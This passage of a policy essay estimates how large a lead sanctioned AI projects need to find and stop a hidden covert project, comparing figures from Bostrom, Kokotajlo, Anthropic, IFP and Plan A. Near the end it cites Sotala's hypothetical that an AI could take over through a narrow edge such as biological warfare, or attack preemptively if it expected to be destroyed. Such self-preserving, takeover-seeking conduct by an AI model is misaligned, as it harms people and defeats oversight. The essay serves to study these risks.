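*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* notes that the plan has an answer to cheating, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If either government cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

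Davidson doubts this would happen fast enough. If detecting the violation took several days, the explosion might already be over, or the cheat might have copied its new AI somewhere safe. A cheat could also disable the shut-off mechanism in advance and send troops to defend the buildings.

Davidson is more worried that a government would choose not to carry out the threat. Each side has to believe that the other would respond to cheating by destroying the cheat's data centres, even though it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of what both countries had built.

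Carrying out the threat would also undo much of the leader's advantage over a hidden project. It would destroy the sanctioned data centres but miss the hidden chips, which nobody would know to target. Plan A has countries keep some chips in storage for such a collapse, in roughly the proportions they had before the deal. The hidden project would therefore still face rivals, though they would be far smaller than the economy it faced before the destruction.

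Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first. Governments would stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through software. They could add chips later if they needed them, but it would be very hard to persuade anyone to destroy valuable data centres. He acknowledges that software leaks to covert projects, so he would design it to run well only on the sanctioned projects' own hardware.

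The choice depends on which hidden project a government fears. If a small group with no access to licensed chips runs the project, growing the sanctioned economy leaves it further behind every year, and choosing slow progress through software would give up that advantage. If a government with a fifth of the world's compute runs it, the growth also increases what the project could seize.

### Capability multiplied by industry

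Most kinds of power depend not only on how capable an AI is, but also on how many copies are running and what machines they can direct. Suppose each copy of the hidden AI does ten times as much useful work as a sanctioned copy, and both need the same computing power. If the sanctioned side has 400 times as many chips and uses the same share of them, its AI does 40 times as much work in total. The sanctioned side would then probably win a contest to manufacture drones, search for software flaws or test vaccines.

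Running more copies of an AI doesn't always make up for lower ability. In chess, an average club player has an Elo rating of about 1500 and a world champion about 2800. At those ratings, the club player would be expected to score about one point in 1,800 games against the champion, and a committee of a thousand club players would not do much better. If deceiving a security team or planning a coup is more like chess than like manufacturing, a small hidden project with the better AI could beat a much larger opponent.

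Capability multiplied by deployed compute and industry is therefore the better measure of whether a leader can outcompete a hidden project, as long as each side keeps control of what it owns. A lead in months and a capability threshold both leave out industry. A ratio of effective compute includes chips but leaves out factories, robots and the years it takes to install defences. If the hidden AI is capable enough to take over licensed data centres, or its owner can order them to run it, their chips count towards the hidden project's total instead of the leader's.

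## Why estimates run from weeks to years

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the usual lag between rival projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI rises from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly complete it before any rival begins its own, so even a lead of a few weeks could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and a lead of a few months will not be decisive.

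To judge the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The follower was about 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. But it was only four months behind on satellites and on intercontinental missiles, and one month behind on human spaceflight. These lags don't show how large a lead the leader would have needed to stop its rival. Both superpowers also had enormous programmes, so a hidden project with few chips might be much further behind.

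In a takeoff of intermediate length, a six-month lead may or may not be enough. In one of Bostrom's examples the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead, so the follower is halfway through when the leader finishes. But suppose it takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

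Bostrom also sketches a model of growth after the crossover. Before the crossover, outside effort doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. Afterwards the AI's own work adds to the outside effort, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months. When the leader reaches that thousandfold increase, a follower six months behind on the same path would be less than four times as capable as the leader was at the crossover, and a follower one month behind would be about 25 times as capable. Bostrom meant the model only as an illustration, and growth would slow near physical limits.

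Others doubted that AI would progress so abruptly. In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the book, participants discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest share of the world's output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Grace added that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

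### Leads that buy time

Some recent estimates are for much more modest goals than domination. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a scenario in which American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese AI in 2028. If an American company then released a model as big an advance as Mythos Preview, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the delay to give democracies time to set rules for AI and strengthen their computer networks. It also thinks this lead would deter aggression and give the United States more leverage over Beijing. In a close race, it argues, companies would be under pressure to release models without enough safety work.

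Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is the lead it thinks the United States might be able to secure if it stopped chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and curbed distillation. It isn't a calculation of how much lead those benefits require. A government might get most of them with a ten-month lead, or might need more than 24 months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these policies, since Chinese companies that distil its models compete with it.

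IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months and attributes it to a tenfold advantage in computing power. The United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but China narrows the gap with approved imports, smuggled chips and cloud services. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the advantage to well over 100-fold, which would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years.

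A rough calculation gives a similar total. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, another tenfold advantage equals about ten months of growth, and adding eight, ten and seven months gives 25. But this sum probably counts some of the benefit twice. As IFP notes, a company with fewer chips has to train smaller models, and smaller models gain less from distillation. Cutting off the company's chips would therefore already reduce how much it gains from distillation.

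IFP wants the United States to keep a lead because it would provide time and bargaining power. It expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States around four months to prepare its defences. A longer lead would give more time, but the lead could vanish if China stole an American model's weights. IFP also expects dangerous capabilities to spread widely eventually, whatever the lead, because the compute needed for a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year.

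Both organisations measure the gap with Chinese companies that release or sell their models, not the lead needed to neutralize a hidden project. IFP treats undeclared data centres as a separate problem and proposes that intelligence agencies search for them much as they track nuclear material.

### The published figures

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Goal | Speed and leakage assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
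| Bostrom | Weeks | Lead over the nearest rival | Dominate the world | Takeoff lasts days or weeks |
| Kokotajlo | 0.3 to 3 years | Lead over everyone else | Dominate the world | Technology advances 10 to 100 times faster; the leader keeps its discoveries private |
| *AI 2027* (officials in the story) | 6 months | Lead over China | Leave a rival defenceless | Algorithms improve 25 times faster; China has stolen one model |
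| Situational Awareness | 1 to 3 years | Lead in superintelligence | Win a war | A century of military progress in under ten years |
| Sytsma | 3 to 24 months | Length of an early advantage | Earn 100 times the rival's income | Growth and imitation vary at random |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months | Lead in model capability | Set rules, deter, bargain | Transformative AI by 2028; less smuggling and distillation |
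| IFP | Over 2 years at best | Lead in model capability | Buy time and leverage | Training efficiency grows at least tenfold a year; no distillation or stolen weights |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None | No lead required | Sabotage a visible project | Rivals can see the project and reach it |
| Plan A, in Astral Codex Ten | Over 10 years | Time a hidden project needs | Stop a hidden project | Few chips; research is public but regulators slow it |

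Only Plan A's figure is about a hidden project, and it measures the time that project would need, not a lead. Plan A expects a hidden project to move so slowly that it could need more than a decade even if it began close behind the sanctioned ones.

Kokotajlo argues that faster progress shortens the lead needed for domination. But it makes inspectors' work harder if the hidden project speeds up too, because the project gets further while they look for it. If a takeoff lasted a month, a lead of a few weeks might be enough to dominate the world, but a 15-month search would end too late to help unless it had begun long before the takeoff.

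### How far each assumption moves the answer

Suppose the authorities need 12 months to find a hidden project and three to stop it. To be harmless, the project must start more than 15 months from the danger point at its own speed. In months of normal frontier progress,

distance needed = (time to find + time to stop) × speed

A project must be more than 1.5 months of normal progress from the danger point if it moves at a tenth of normal speed, and more than 45 months if it moves at three times normal speed.

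Both speeds are plausible. A tenth of normal speed is roughly the pace in Plan A, and Davidson and Houlden think a company with fully automated research would probably reach at least three times normal speed. A hidden project would have fewer chips than that company, so three times normal speed is probably near the top of its range.

The leader may itself be some way short of the danger point, or past it, so the lead needed is

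lead needed = distance needed − distance from the leader to the danger point

If the covert project moves at normal speed and the danger point is exactly where the leader is now, the leader needs a 15-month lead. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Lead needed, in months of normal progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden project's speed | 0.1 to 3 times normal | 1.5 to 45 | 43.5 |
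| Time to find it | 3 to 36 months | 6 to 39 | 33 |
| Danger point | 12 months beyond the leader to 12 months short of it | 3 to 27 | 24 |
| Time to stop it | 1 to 12 months | 13 to 24 | 11 |
| Leaked research | None to 38% of frontier progress | 15 to 21 | 6 |

The ranking depends on the ranges, several of which are guesses. If the authorities have a 20 percent chance of finding the project each year, they need about three years, the top of the range in the table, to have an even chance of finding it. If the yearly chance is only 5 percent, they need 13.5 years. The lead needed would be 165 months, and the time to find the project would matter more than the project's speed.

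Chip smuggling suggests that the search for a covert project could be long. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e, but the median estimate of the true total is 660,000. If that is right, more than half of the smuggled chips left no clear public trace. This share probably overstates what inspectors would miss, because intelligence agencies may know about some of these chips and a treaty would give inspectors records that reporters don't have.

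The danger point is the least understood of the five. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI might not need to be far more intelligent than people to take over. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one skill, such as biological warfare, could be enough. The danger point might then be below the capability that the sanctioned projects have already reached, and a rival could reach it while still seeming safely behind them.

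On the other hand, an AI that wrecked civilization would also lose the power stations it runs on, so it would need some ability to rebuild. This raises the level of capability at which it becomes dangerous. But Sotala adds that an AI that expected people to destroy it might attack even if it wasn't sure it could rebuild. An attempt to stop a hidden project could therefore cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

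For a slow project, the lead needed depends more on the danger point than on anything the inspectors do. At a tenth of normal speed, lengthening the search from three months to 36 raises the lead needed from 0.6 months to 3.9 months, while putting the danger point 12 months below the leader's level raises the lead needed to 13.5 months. For a project at three times normal speed, the longer search alone raises the lead needed from 18 months to 117 months.

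Leaks come last in the table partly because the project in the example already moves at normal speed. The 38 percent is one Plan A author's estimate for a policy of publishing all research. If a project could reach only a tenth of normal speed on its own, leaks would raise that to nearly half, and the lead needed would rise from 1.5 months to about seven. But the project might not be able to use everything it read. Bostrom compares followers to racing cyclists, who lose the shelter of the riders in front if they fall too far back. A project with a two-hundredth of the leader's research compute might likewise be unable to use methods that work only at large scale.

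Theft of model weights reduces the lead the authorities have without changing the lead they need. In the original example, if a spy copied the leader's best model on the day the secret work began, the authorities would have a lead of zero when they needed 15 months. They would still be safe if the danger point were more than 15 months beyond the leader.

The time needed to stop the project can also matter more than every other factor. If the project's owner has nuclear weapons and the leader never dares to act, that time has no upper limit, and no lead is large enough unless the leader can outcompete the project.

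### Facts, units and goals

Some of the disagreements disappear when the figures are in the same unit. Kokotajlo's four months at a hundredfold speed-up, his three years at a tenfold speed-up, and the top of Aschenbrenner's range in Situational Awareness all equal about 30 years of progress at the old pace. In the worked example, 1.5 months and 45 months are both 15 months of the hidden project's own time. But officials can't simply choose the convenient unit, because converting between units requires knowing how fast the project is moving.

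Other figures differ because the lead is meant to serve different goals. An official could, without contradiction, agree with Anthropic that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help the United States set rules for AI, and with Hendrycks and his co-authors that a country with no lead could sabotage a giant data centre.

Bostrom and Christiano disagreed about a factual question, whether AI would improve abruptly and take the world by surprise. Plan A's disagreement with critics who think a hidden project would need far less than a decade is also factual. So are the questions of how long inspectors would take to find the project and whether defences could keep up with attacks. Measuring the lead in a different unit will not settle any of these questions.

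Research could clarify some of these facts before anyone signs an agreement. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the team's analysis of covert projects as having much room for improvement with further work. IFP proposes a competition in which teams with small computing clusters make mock agreements, then win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. The results would show how well monitoring works at declared sites, though IFP warns that no contest could match the efforts of a determined government. The competition also wouldn't involve searching for hidden buildings, so it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how long it takes to find one.
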